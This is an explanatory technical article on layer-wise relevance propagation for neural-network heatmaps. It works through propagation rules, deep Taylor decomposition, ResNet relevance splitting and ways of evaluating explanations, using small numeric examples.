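# Selective layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining convolutional and recurrent networks

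## What does a relevance heatmap show?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining one prediction of a neural network. An image classifier gives a photograph a score for each class it has learned, such as "rooster" or "scooter", but the score does not show which part of the photograph produced it. LRP divides the score among the network's neurons, layer by layer from the output backwards, until every pixel has a share. In a text classifier, each word gets a share instead. This share is called the relevance of the pixel or word, and a heatmap shows the relevance of every pixel or word in the input.

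Heatmaps can catch models that reach right answers for bad reasons. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues describe a competition-winning model that recognised pictures of horses by a copyright tag. Nobody can find such a fault by reading the numbers inside a large network. VGG-16, a popular image classifier, for example, has 138 million weights and needs 15.5 billion operations to classify one 224 by 224 pixel image.

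### What a network computes

A neural network consists of successive layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant, the bias. An activation function turns this sum into the neuron's output, its activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training fixes the weights and biases, while the activations vary with the input.

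Some layers of a convolutional network apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image, so each neuron in them responds to one local pattern in one place. Pooling layers condense the result by keeping only the largest activation in a neighbourhood (max-pooling) or the mean (average pooling). Convolution also works on text, where the weights slide along neighbouring words. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next, so its final output can depend on the first word as well as the last.

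The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, whose value is the class score. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. A class can therefore gain probability just because another class's score has dropped. LRP normally explains the score before softmax. Samek and colleagues start from this score for images, and *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) does the same for text.

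The gradient of a score is the list of its rates of change, one for each input, when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train the network, also computes this gradient efficiently.

### Sensitivity and contribution

It is tempting to use the gradient itself as the explanation and to colour the pixels to which the score reacts most. This is sensitivity analysis, and it measures something other than relevance. A model with two inputs is enough to see the difference. Let

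score = 3x₁ − 2x₂

and let the input be x = (2, 1). The score is then 3·2 − 2·1 = 4.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input value | 2 | 1 | |
| Gradient | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Squared gradient | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Contribution (weight times input) | 6 | −2 | 4 |

The gradient describes how the score would change if an input changed. For example, raising x₁ by 0.1 would add 0.3. The contribution is the part of the present score that an input supplies. Here x₁ supplies 6 and x₂ subtracts 2, and this is the only row whose entries add up to the score. The table includes the squared gradient because sensitivity analysis often uses it. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) point out in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that its entries add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures local variation and does not explain the score.

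If x₁ is zero, its gradient is still 3, but its contribution is zero. For example, if x₁ indicates whether the picture contains a wheel, adding a wheel would raise the score, but there is no wheel in the picture to contribute to it. Montavon and colleagues explain that, for a car detector, sensitivity analysis finds what would make the image more or less a car, while decomposing the score finds what makes it a car.

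*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) shows the same effect in a photograph of a scooter. Areas of empty street are highly sensitive because adding a motorbike-like shape there would raise the scooter score. The LRP heatmap marks only the scooter-like structures present in the photograph.

The two quantities can disagree almost completely. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation example of chaos, and compared several explanation methods on it. The correlation between the gradient and the contribution methods, including LRP, was between −0.08 and 0.02 with signs included, and at most 0.35 with signs ignored. Because the system's equations are known, they could also compute reference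 values for each kind of explanation without the network, and each reference agreed best with the methods it was meant to match. The exact figures will not carry over to image classifiers, which are very different from a forecasting network with three inputs, but the disagreement here cannot be explained by one family of methods being broken.

The gradient can still be used to compute contributions. In the example, multiplying each gradient by its input gives the exact contributions, 6 and −2. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, prove that the most basic LRP rule gives this same product in any network of ReLU and max-pooling neurons. Sensitivity and contribution differ in whether the calculation includes the input's value.

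Each input's contribution to a score is obvious in a weighted sum but much less so in other functions. For example, if the score equals x·y, then at x = 2 and y = 3 it is 6. Gradient times input assigns 6 to each input, for a total of 12. No way of splitting the true 6 is plainly right, because the score is zero if either input is zero. Deep networks contain many such interactions. Their gradients also tend to change abruptly from point to point, which Samek and colleagues give as a reason why explanations that treat the whole network in one step are noisy. LRP instead divides relevance one neuron at a time, and each neuron computes little more than a weighted sum.

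### How the score travels back to the input

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for neural networks and for an older kind of image classifier that counts local features. Landecker and co-workers had already proposed redistributing a prediction through hierarchical networks in 2013. The 2015 paper made this a general scheme and applied it to a ready-made network with 1,000 image classes. Researchers later extended LRP to recurrent networks.

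An ordinary forward pass first computes the activations and class scores. The user then picks a class to explain, which need not be the one the network predicted. The user sets the starting relevance to that class's score on its output neuron and to zero on all other output neurons.

From there the calculation runs downwards. Write Rₖ for the relevance of a neuron k. This neuron divides Rₖ into portions, which Bach and colleagues call messages, and sends one to each neuron i that feeds it. With Rᵢ←ₖ for the message from k to i, the portions must add up to what neuron k had:

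Rₖ = Σᵢ Rᵢ←ₖ

The relevance of a neuron in the lower layer is the sum of the messages that arrive there:

Rᵢ = Σₖ Rᵢ←ₖ

The same two steps repeat for each layer until the messages reach the pixels.

Bach and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a network of seven neurons: inputs 1 to 3, a middle layer of neurons 4 to 6, and output neuron 7. Suppose that the score is 4 and that neuron 7 sends 3, 2 and −1 to neurons 4, 5 and 6. The next round of messages might look like this (the numbers are invented, and a dash means that the two neurons have no connection):

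| Sender | To input 1 | To input 2 | To input 3 | Total sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 4 | 2 | 1 | – | 3 |
| Neuron 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Neuron 6 | – | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Total received | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Each row adds up to the relevance of the neuron that sends it, and each column to the relevance of the input that receives it. The grand total is the same whether one adds the rows first or the columns first, so the inputs together hold exactly what the middle layer held. In symbols:

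Σₖ Rₖ = Σₖ Σᵢ Rᵢ←ₖ = Σᵢ Σₖ Rᵢ←ₖ = Σᵢ Rᵢ

Since this holds for every pair of neighbouring layers, the relevance values in each layer add up to the starting score. This property is called conservation. Montavon and colleagues compare it to an electrical circuit, where the current into each junction equals the current out, so the current into the whole circuit also equals the current out.

Biases make the equality approximate in practice. If the earlier example had a bias of 1, the score would be 5, but the two inputs would still contribute only 6 − 2 = 4. The remaining 1 comes from the bias, not from any pixel. One can leave it with the bias or spread it over the inputs.

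Conservation alone does not make a good explanation, and Bach and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. If the score of 4 is divided in proportion to the sizes of the contributions, 6 and 2, ignoring their signs, then x₁ receives 3 and x₂ receives 1. The total is correct, but x₂ appears to support a score that it lowers. The two equations restrict the messages but do not determine them. A propagation rule determines them by giving a formula for how a neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it. Most rules follow the contributions from the forward pass in some way. Different rules applied to the same network and photograph can produce visibly different heatmaps.

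### Reading a heatmap

Positive relevance marks evidence for the class being explained, and negative relevance marks evidence against it. For a classifier that separates urban scenes from everything else, Samek and colleagues would expect positive values on buildings and cars and negative values on trees. Heatmaps often show positive values in red and negative values in blue, as *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* does for images of tissue. Some propagation rules discard negative contributions, so a heatmap without blue may reflect the rule rather than a lack of evidence against the class.

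An input with relevance near zero may have played no part, or it may have supplied evidence in both directions that cancelled out, as input 3 does in the table of messages.

The strength of the colours can also be misleading. Before drawing a heatmap, programs commonly divide all values by the largest absolute value in the image, so that they lie between −1 and 1. Bach and colleagues warn that this can make weak evidence look prominent, particularly when the image contains no known class. For comparisons across images, they suggest dividing by the maximum over the whole set.

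Because relevance is additive, users can sum it over any group of inputs. In an image, they can add up the relevance of a pixel's red, green and blue values to get one number per pixel. Arras and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks to sort newsgroup posts into twenty topics, summed relevance over the 300 numbers that represent each word. Over all the test posts, the words with the highest relevance for the space topic in their best network were "spacecraft" (11.0) and "orbit" (10.8), and the top word for medicine was "symptoms" (7.3). Sums over larger regions can show how much a classifier relies on an object's surroundings. Samek, Montavon and colleagues compared the relevance inside and outside the box around the labelled object for 20 classes of photographs. Most of the relevance was inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, but the classifier relied a good deal on the rest of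 the room for chairs and sofas.

A heatmap shows how the model used its input, so a poor model can produce an odd heatmap. Arras and colleagues also explained a simpler classifier, based on word counts, that was about as accurate as their networks. For the medicine topic, it gave large relevance to words like "the" and "is", and in one post it treated "sickness" as evidence against medicine. Arras and colleagues attribute part of this behaviour to accidents of word frequency, which are a property of the classifier and its training data.

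But an odd heatmap can also come from the explanation method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that under certain LRP rules an input with no effect on the score can still receive relevance. Researchers need separate tests to determine whether the method is the cause, because they can't tell from the heatmap alone.

### What "selective" means

Much of the later work on LRP tries to make heatmaps less noisy, or more specific to one class, by propagating relevance selectively in one of three ways. Some methods choose a propagation rule for each layer, so that the layers near the output follow one formula and those near the pixels another. Such sets of rules are usually called composite rules, and all neurons still take part. Other methods choose neurons by their gradients, as selective layer-wise relevance propagation (SLRP), a method from 2021, does.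 A third group chooses neurons by the size of their contributions. Huber, Schiller and André use this approach in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) to explain programs that have learned to play Atari video games. The narrower term "selection" covers only the methods that choose neurons, because only they pass relevance through some neurons of a layer and withhold it from the rest.

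## How is relevance passed back through a convolutional network?

The propagation rules for convolutional networks differ mainly in how they turn the contributions from the forward pass into messages. If a lower neuron i has activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢₖ to neuron k, its contribution to k is

zᵢₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ

The sum of these contributions and the neuron's bias, before ReLU, is zₖ.

One small neuron with three inputs and no bias can serve as an example for all the rules:

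| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 2 | 1 | |
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 1 | |
| Contribution | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron's own activation is 1. Suppose that its relevance is also 1.

### The propagation rules

The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

Rᵢ←ₖ = (zᵢₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

In the example, the inputs receive messages of 2, −2 and 1. Their signs match those of the contributions and their total is still 1, but their absolute values add up to 5. LRP-0 magnifies contributions that nearly cancel. If the third weight were 0.1, the contributions would add up to 0.1, and a relevance of 1 would produce messages of 20, −20 and 1.

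The epsilon rule dampens this effect by adding a small positive number ε to the denominator:

Rᵢ←ₖ = zᵢₖ / (zₖ + ε) · Rₖ

If zₖ is negative, the rule subtracts ε instead, so the denominator always moves away from zero. With ε = 0.25, the example's denominator grows from 1 to 1.25, and the messages shrink to 1.6, −1.6 and 0.8. They add up to 0.8 instead of 1, so the rule no longer conserves relevance exactly. At the same ε, a neuron whose contributions add up to 10 loses about 2% of its relevance, while one whose contributions add up to 0.05 loses 83%. Relevance therefore disappears mostly where the evidence is weak or contradictory, which makes the heatmap sparser.

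The gamma rule keeps the total but favours positive contributions. Write w⁺ for the positive part of a weight, which is the weight itself if it is positive and zero otherwise. The rule is

Rᵢ←ₖ = aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) / Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) · Rₖ

With γ = 1, positive weights double and negative ones stay the same. The example's contributions become 4, −2 and 2, and the messages are 1, −0.5 and 0.5. A larger γ weakens the negative messages further, so at γ = 10, input 2 receives only −0.06.

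The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ₖ = (α · zᵢₖ⁺ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁺ − β · zᵢₖ⁻ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁻) · Rₖ

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a contribution. The user chooses α and β so that α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0, which keeps the total relevance constant as long as the neuron has contributions of both signs. With α = 2 and β = 1, inputs 1 and 3 share a relevance of 2 and input 2 receives −1, so the messages are 4/3, −1 and 2/3. Their absolute values add up to 3. With these settings, that sum never exceeds three times the neuron's relevance, however closely the contributions cancel. Samek and colleagues describe the resulting heatmaps as sharp, and Montavon and colleagues note that for images a non-zero β makes them sparser.

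Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+-rule, which divides relevance among positive contributions only:

Rᵢ←ₖ = zᵢₖ⁺ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁺ · Rₖ

Inputs 1 and 3 now receive 2/3 and 1/3, and input 2 receives nothing. The gamma rule approaches the same result as γ grows. No message can be larger than the relevance it came from, so the heatmap is smooth. However, the heatmap cannot show evidence against the class, and heatmaps for different classes can look almost the same.

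The gamma, alpha-beta and z+ rules assume that activations are zero or positive, as ReLU guarantees. Pixel values can be negative, because programs usually shift and rescale colours before the first layer. For this layer, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, propose the zB-rule, which uses the lowest and highest values, lᵢ and hᵢ, that each pixel can take:

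Rᵢ←ₖ = (aᵢwᵢₖ − lᵢwᵢₖ⁺ − hᵢwᵢₖ⁻) / Σⱼ (aⱼwⱼₖ − lⱼwⱼₖ⁺ − hⱼwⱼₖ⁻) · Rₖ

The numerator measures how far a pixel is from its least favourable value, which is the lowest value for a positive weight and the highest for a negative weight. If the example's inputs could range from −1 to 3, the messages would be 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. Input 2 receives some relevance because its value of 2 lowers the neuron's activation less than a value of 3 would.

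A dark pixel can therefore gain relevance because it is not bright. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a guide to programming LRP, shows this with handwritten digits. The heatmap for a "3" marks two bars of empty background beside the digit, where ink would probably turn it into an "8".

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total | Total of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
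| Epsilon (ε = 0.25) | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | 4/3 | −1 | 2/3 | 1 | 3 |
| z+ | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| zB (range −1 to 3) | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 1 | 1 |

The last column gives a rough indication of noise. If a rule turns a relevance of 1 into messages whose absolute values add up to 5, large positive and negative values can build up over many layers.

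### Why LRP-0 inherits the noise of the gradient

LRP-0 is the basic rule that matches gradient times input in ReLU networks. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, credit Shrikumar and co-workers with noticing this in 2016. For a network without biases, the proof starts at the output and works down. Write gₖ for the gradient of the score with respect to aₖ. For the output neuron, the relevance is the score itself and the gradient is 1, so Rₖ = aₖgₖ. Now suppose that this equation holds in some layer. An active neuron without a bias has aₖ = zₖ, so a neuron in the layer below receives

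Rᵢ = Σₖ (aᵢwᵢₖ / aₖ) · aₖgₖ = aᵢ Σₖ wᵢₖgₖ = aᵢgᵢ

The activation aₖ cancels, and the last step is the chain rule, which backpropagation also uses. Inactive neurons pass on no relevance and do not affect the gradient. Repeating the step down to the input gives each pixel a relevance equal to its value times its gradient.

LRP-0 therefore changes as abruptly as the gradient, because a slight change to an image can switch many neurons on or off. This problem, known as shattered gradients, makes heatmaps noisy and gets worse with depth. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the one computed by the top few layers. The exact equivalence does not hold for the other rules because their denominators differ from aₖ and so do not cancel as they do in the proof.

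### Deriving the rules from a Taylor expansion

Bach and colleagues designed their rules to satisfy conservation, but the choice among them was based largely on experience. Montavon and colleagues introduced deep Taylor decomposition, along with the zB-rule, as an attempt to derive rules from a mathematical principle.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus one term for each input. Each term is the gradient at that point times the input's distance from it. If the function is zero at the reference point, these terms divide the function's whole value among the inputs. For a classifier that detects buildings, Montavon and colleagues suggest that an ideal reference point would be the same picture with the building blurred. The trees and sky would be identical in both pictures, so they would receive no relevance.

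Finding such a point for an entire network is slow and may fail. Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands one neuron's relevance at a time, as a function of the activations just below. It assumes that this function has the form

Rₖ = cₖ · max(0, Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ + bₖ)

where bₖ is the bias and cₖ is a constant. In other words, relevance is a fixed multiple of the neuron's activation. If ãᵢ is the value of input i at the reference point, the message is

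Rᵢ←ₖ = (aᵢ − ãᵢ) · wᵢₖ · cₖ

Different reference points give different rules. For the example neuron, whose inputs are (1, 2, 1) and for which cₖ is 1, they are:

| Rule | Reference point | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0, 0) | 2.45 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.25) | (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) | 1.96 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) | 0.87 |
| z+ | (2/3, 2, 2/3) | 0.47 |
| w² | (2/3, 13/6, 5/6) | 0.41 |

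Under the z+-rule, for example, input 1 falls from 1 to 2/3 at the reference point, and multiplying this difference of 1/3 by the weight of 2 gives a message of 2/3. Input 2 does not change, so it receives no relevance. The w²-rule uses the nearest point where the neuron's sum is zero. It divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and suits first-layer inputs that can take any value. Under the epsilon rule, the neuron's value at the reference point is 0.2 instead of zero, and the rule loses this amount of relevance. Alpha-beta rules other than the z+-rule have no such derivation.

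Samek and colleagues attribute the noise of LRP-0 to the distance between the input and the rule's reference point. LRP-0 uses the origin, which is usually far from the real input, so the comparison includes irrelevant differences. The epsilon and gamma rules use reference points closer to the input.

Montavon and colleagues tried the method on a network with a single layer of 400 hidden neurons. Each picture showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to detect whether one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3. Sensitivity analysis placed much of its relevance on the empty border. A direct search for the nearest reference point of the whole network gave selective heatmaps but lost a large part of the relevance. The w²-rule conserved the relevance, but its heatmaps were blurred and did not quite line up with the digits. The zB-rule's heatmaps were also blurred, but they covered the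 whole digit and lined up well with it.

This network has only one hidden layer, but the main objection to deep Taylor decomposition concerns deeper networks. The assumed form of Rₖ is exact for the output neuron, whose relevance equals its activation. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, argue that relevance does not equal activation in any lower layer, and that the method's foundation is therefore unsound. They also show that including the higher-order terms of the expansion would not change the rules, so the approximation does not cause the problem.

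Samek and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that relevance is proportional to activation. They note that after a step of the gamma rule, a lower neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor that depends on the other activations only through two nested sums. This factor should vary little when one activation changes, so they treat it as constant and repeat the argument in the next layer. The assumption is therefore plausible, but they do not show how large the error becomes after many layers.

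Sixt and Landgraf reply that no single constant can hold for all inputs, because another input may produce a completely different score. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. The constant can hold within a region, so a valid reference point must lie in the same region as the input, but nothing in the rules ensures this. To check, they computed the reference points for 1,000 random inputs to an untrained three-layer network with ten neurons per layer. If the points were valid, the network's gradient at each would match the gradient at the input. Every rule they tried failed for some inputs, and for the gamma rule with γ = 1 the gradients matched in only 38.7% of cases. The percentages might differ for a trained network, but deeper networks can have many more regions, which makes a match harder.

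They also prove that if the reference point stays fixed within each region, the theory leads back to a form of gradient times input, the method it was meant to improve on. If the reference point moves with the input, its rate of change enters the formula and can produce any explanation, so the theory doesn't single out a rule. The formulas still conserve relevance where they did before, but their derivation gives little reason to trust one over another, and any rule has to be justified by tests.

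### Convolution, pooling and biases

Convolutional layers need no special rule, because each neuron computes a weighted sum over a small window. Neurons in the same feature map share their weights but receive different activations, so they divide their relevance differently. For example, with a row of inputs (3, 1, 2) and a filter with weights 1 and 2, the sum is 3·1 + 1·2 = 5 in the first window and 1·1 + 2·2 = 5 in the second. If each neuron has a relevance of 5, LRP-0 sends 3 and 2 back to the inputs in the first window, and 1 and 4 to those in the second. The middle input belongs to both windows, so it receives 2 + 1 = 3. ReLU passes relevance back unchanged, as *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes.

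For pooling, researchers use several conventions. Suppose that a pooling window contains the activations 4, 2, 1 and 1 and has a relevance of 4:

| Treatment | Relevance of the four inputs |
|---|---|
| All to the largest activation | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| In proportion to activation | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Equal shares | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Samek and colleagues give all the relevance of a max-pooling neuron to the largest activation, since only that one determined the output. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so they apply the ordinary rules, which divide relevance in proportion to activation. Gu and colleagues instead divide it equally among the inputs. Montavon treats max-pooling layers as average pooling when passing relevance back, which gives relevance to inputs that had no effect on the output. The choice affects how sharp a heatmap looks. Gu and colleagues found sharper heatmaps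 for VGG-16 than for GoogLeNet, another image classifier, and attribute the difference to GoogLeNet's average-pooling layers.

Gu and colleagues bypass biases, so the inputs also receive the bias's share of the relevance. If the example neuron had a bias of 1, so that its activation and relevance were both 2, bypassing the bias under LRP-0 would double the messages from 2, −2 and 1 to 4, −4 and 2. The total would be correct, but the inputs would receive credit for the bias's contribution.

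### Normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each feature map to keep activations in a convenient range during training. After training, it multiplies every value in the map by one fixed number and adds another, so we can merge it into the neighbouring convolutional or fully connected layer by changing that layer's weights and biases. (In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives input from the whole layer below.) Samek and colleagues recommend merging before LRP begins, so that relevance passes back only through weighted sums, ReLU and pooling. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* also tries keeping the layer separate and applying the same rule to it as to convolutions.

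Local renormalisation, used in some older networks, is harder to handle because it divides a neuron's activation by a quantity that grows with the squared activations of its neighbours. It is therefore not a weighted sum and cannot be merged. One option is to ignore the neighbours and pass relevance straight through. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) instead uses a Taylor expansion, which gives each neighbour a share proportional to its squared activation. This share usually has the opposite sign because the neighbours suppress the neuron.

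Binder and colleagues compared the two treatments with a deletion test. They replaced pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the class score. A smaller area means the score fell faster, so the pixels ranked as most relevant mattered more to the score. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images of ten kinds of object, the Taylor treatment reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with the epsilon rule (ε = 0.01) and from 56.13 to 53.82 with the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1).

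They repeated the test on 5,000 images each from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and MIT Places, a collection of scenes. The Taylor treatment lowered the area by 25 to 36 points with ε at 0.01 or 1, changed it by at most 2 points with the alpha-beta and z+ rules, and made the heatmaps worse with ε = 100. The choice of rule mattered at least as much. On both collections, the epsilon rule with ε = 1 was best at ranking individual pixels, and the z+ rule, the smoothest, was worst, about 50 points behind the alpha-beta rule with α = 2.

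### Skip connections in ResNet

ResNet is a widely used family of image classifiers built from blocks of layers. In each block, a skip connection adds the block's input to the output of its layers. When relevance propagation works back through a block, it must divide the relevance of this sum between the skip connection and the layers.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, propose two ways to do this, which they call relevance splitting. Symmetric splitting gives half to each path. Ratio-based splitting divides in proportion to the sizes of the two values that the block added. If the skip connection supplied hₛ and the layers supplied hₘ, the skip connection receives

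Rₛ = |hₛ| / (|hₛ| + |hₘ|) · R

and the layers receive the rest. Suppose that hₛ = 3, hₘ = −1 and R = 2. The ratio-based shares are 1.5 and 0.5, while LRP-0 would give 3 and −1. Using sizes avoids dividing by a sum that may be close to zero, but it also gives positive relevance to a path that lowered the result.

Otsuki and colleagues use the z+-rule for the weighted layers and pass relevance unchanged through batch normalisation. They then round the finished heatmap to eight levels, a step called heat quantization. For 100 ImageNet images, they confirmed that relevance at three depths of the 50-layer ResNet50 added up to the network's output before this rounding, which may change the total.

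To test the method, they used 1,000 images each from ImageNet and from a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They combined a deletion score with an insertion score, which measures how fast the class probability rises when pixels return to an empty image in order of relevance. Subtracting the first from the second gives a single score, where higher is better:

| Method | Bird species | ImageNet |
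|---|---|---|
| LRP without splitting | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 45.3 | 37.1 |
| Score-CAM | 45.7 | 35.5 |
| Relevance splitting | 58.2 | 54.5 |

Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap by weighting the last convolutional layer's feature maps with gradients. Score-CAM is a variant that doesn't use gradients.

In further runs on ImageNet, ratio-based splitting at every skip connection scored 54.5 and symmetric splitting scored 51.7. Both scored 51.0 when relevance bypassed the skip connections that copy their input unchanged. Rounding had a larger effect, as a variant that scored 51.0 with it scored 37.6 without it, about the same as Grad-CAM. Much of the advantage over Grad-CAM therefore depends on rounding the finished heatmap. Rounding to eight levels leaves many pixels tied, and the test then removes the tied pixels in an order that doesn't depend on their relevance. The scores support using skip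 connections in the backward pass, but they are weaker evidence of the quality of the unrounded relevance.

### A rule without the small denominator

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, blame the noise of LRP-0 on division by small sums and propose a rule, relative LRP, that leaves the division out. In a fully connected layer it is

Rᵢ←ₖ = aᵢwᵢₖRₖ / Mₖ

where Mₖ is the number of inputs to neuron k. Convolutional layers use the same idea with a further scaling factor. The rule has no settings to tune.

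Their diagnosis is only partly right. In a network without biases, a neuron with a tiny sum also has a tiny relevance, and the two cancel, as in the proof that LRP-0 equals gradient times input. Small sums cause problems when the denominator omits the bias, as in the version of LRP-0 that Nyiri and Gibaru start from. For example, a neuron whose contributions add up to 0.01 and whose bias is 1 has an activation of 1.01. If its relevance is of similar size, dividing by 0.01 magnifies it about a hundredfold.

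For the example neuron, relative LRP gives 2/3, −2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 1/3. Nyiri and Gibaru describe this as conservation up to a factor, but the factor differs between neurons. A neuron with three inputs whose contributions add up to 6 would pass on twice its relevance instead of a third of it. The rule therefore favours strongly activated neurons, and its heatmaps are not just rescaled versions of those from LRP-0. In ResNet, the method also has to rescale the relevance of each path so that the total relevance is the same at both ends of a block, which brings back a division.

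Nyiri and Gibaru tested relative LRP by keeping only the most relevant inputs, setting the rest to zero and measuring how often the network still gave the right answer. For a classifier of cats and dogs based on VGG-16, accuracy with 15% of the inputs was 0.81, against 0.62 for the best of the other LRP rules. On 2,000 synthetic images in the 1,000 ImageNet classes, relative LRP did better than the other rules on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50 when few pixels remained. The epsilon rule reached only about 2.5% accuracy on the VGG networks with a quarter of the pixels, and on ResNet50 its values overflowed unless ε was larger than 1.

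The comparison is less demanding than it appears from these numbers. Each competitor used a single rule with a fixed setting, although LRP users commonly assign different rules to different layers. One competitor was a version of the alpha-beta rule that gives positive relevance to negative contributions. It would assign 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 to the example's inputs, giving the most relevance to the input that lowers the neuron's activation. Nyiri and Gibaru used this version in several comparisons of relevance maps with the outlines of labelled objects. Relative LRP marked anemone fish well, but no method did well on ice cream. Nyiri and Gibaru suspect that the network recognised the ice cream pictures from other objects in them.

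### The backward pass as an algorithm

A program has to store every layer's activations during the forward pass, because the backward pass uses them. Montavon breaks the work for each weighted layer into four steps, where ρ(w) stands for the weight after any change that the rule makes to it:

1. Compute zₖ = ε + Σᵢ aᵢρ(wᵢₖ) for every upper neuron, including the bias if there is one.
2. Divide its relevance by this sum: sₖ = Rₖ / zₖ.
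3. Send the result back through the weights: cᵢ = Σₖ ρ(wᵢₖ)sₖ.
4. Multiply by the lower activation: Rᵢ = aᵢcᵢ.

For LRP-0, ρ leaves the weights unchanged and ε is zero or negligible. The epsilon rule uses a larger ε, and the gamma rule uses ρ(w) = w + γw⁺. With γ = 1, step 1 gives 4 for the example neuron and step 2 gives 0.25. Step 3 multiplies the changed weights (4, −1, 2) by 0.25 to get (1, −0.25, 0.5), and step 4 multiplies these by the activations (1, 2, 1) to get 1, −0.5 and 0.5.

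In a convolutional layer, step 1 is an ordinary forward pass with changed weights. Step 3 is the gradient of Σₖ zₖsₖ with respect to the lower activations, with sₖ held constant. Standard software computes both, so the backward pass needs no hand-written convolution code. The zB-rule follows the same steps but also needs copies of the layer for the lowest and highest pixel values.

Montavon applies the procedure to a photograph of a castle. VGG-16 gives "castle" a score of 11.0 and "church" 9.5. His program uses LRP-0 in the top layers, the epsilon rule in the middle, the gamma rule in the lower layers and the zB-rule at the pixels. The heatmaps become more detailed from layer to layer. The last one shows the outline of the castle in red. A traffic sign and a roof on the left are blue, which marks them as evidence against the class.

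Samek and colleagues say that LRP takes about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass, and that programs running on graphics processors can produce hundreds of heatmaps per second. On ResNet50, Otsuki and colleagues measured 40.7 milliseconds per image for the forward pass and the heatmap together, compared with 4.66 milliseconds for classification alone. Explaining a second class for the same image takes another backward pass, but the program can reuse the stored activations.

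## How can a heatmap be tested?

Researchers have to choose between propagation rules by testing the heatmaps, but there is usually no correct heatmap to compare them with. People can't label how much each pixel contributed to a network's score the way they label the objects in a photograph. Samek and colleagues add that there is still no agreed mathematical definition of an explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025), which proposes unit tests for explanation methods, notes that without correct answers, most measures only roughly indicate how a method compares with others.

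### Faithfulness, agreement with the object, and clarity

A heatmap is faithful if it marks what the model used. It agrees with the labelled object if most of its relevance lies on the part of the image that people labelled. It is clear if people can read it easily, which usually means it contains little noise.

A heatmap can have one of these properties without the others. For the model that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a faithful heatmap would mark the tag and not the horse. A neat outline of the horse would agree with the label and be easy to read, but it would hide the model's reliance on the tag. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and has no access to the network. The two can look very similar, so a plausible heatmap is weak evidence that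 the method behind it explains the model.

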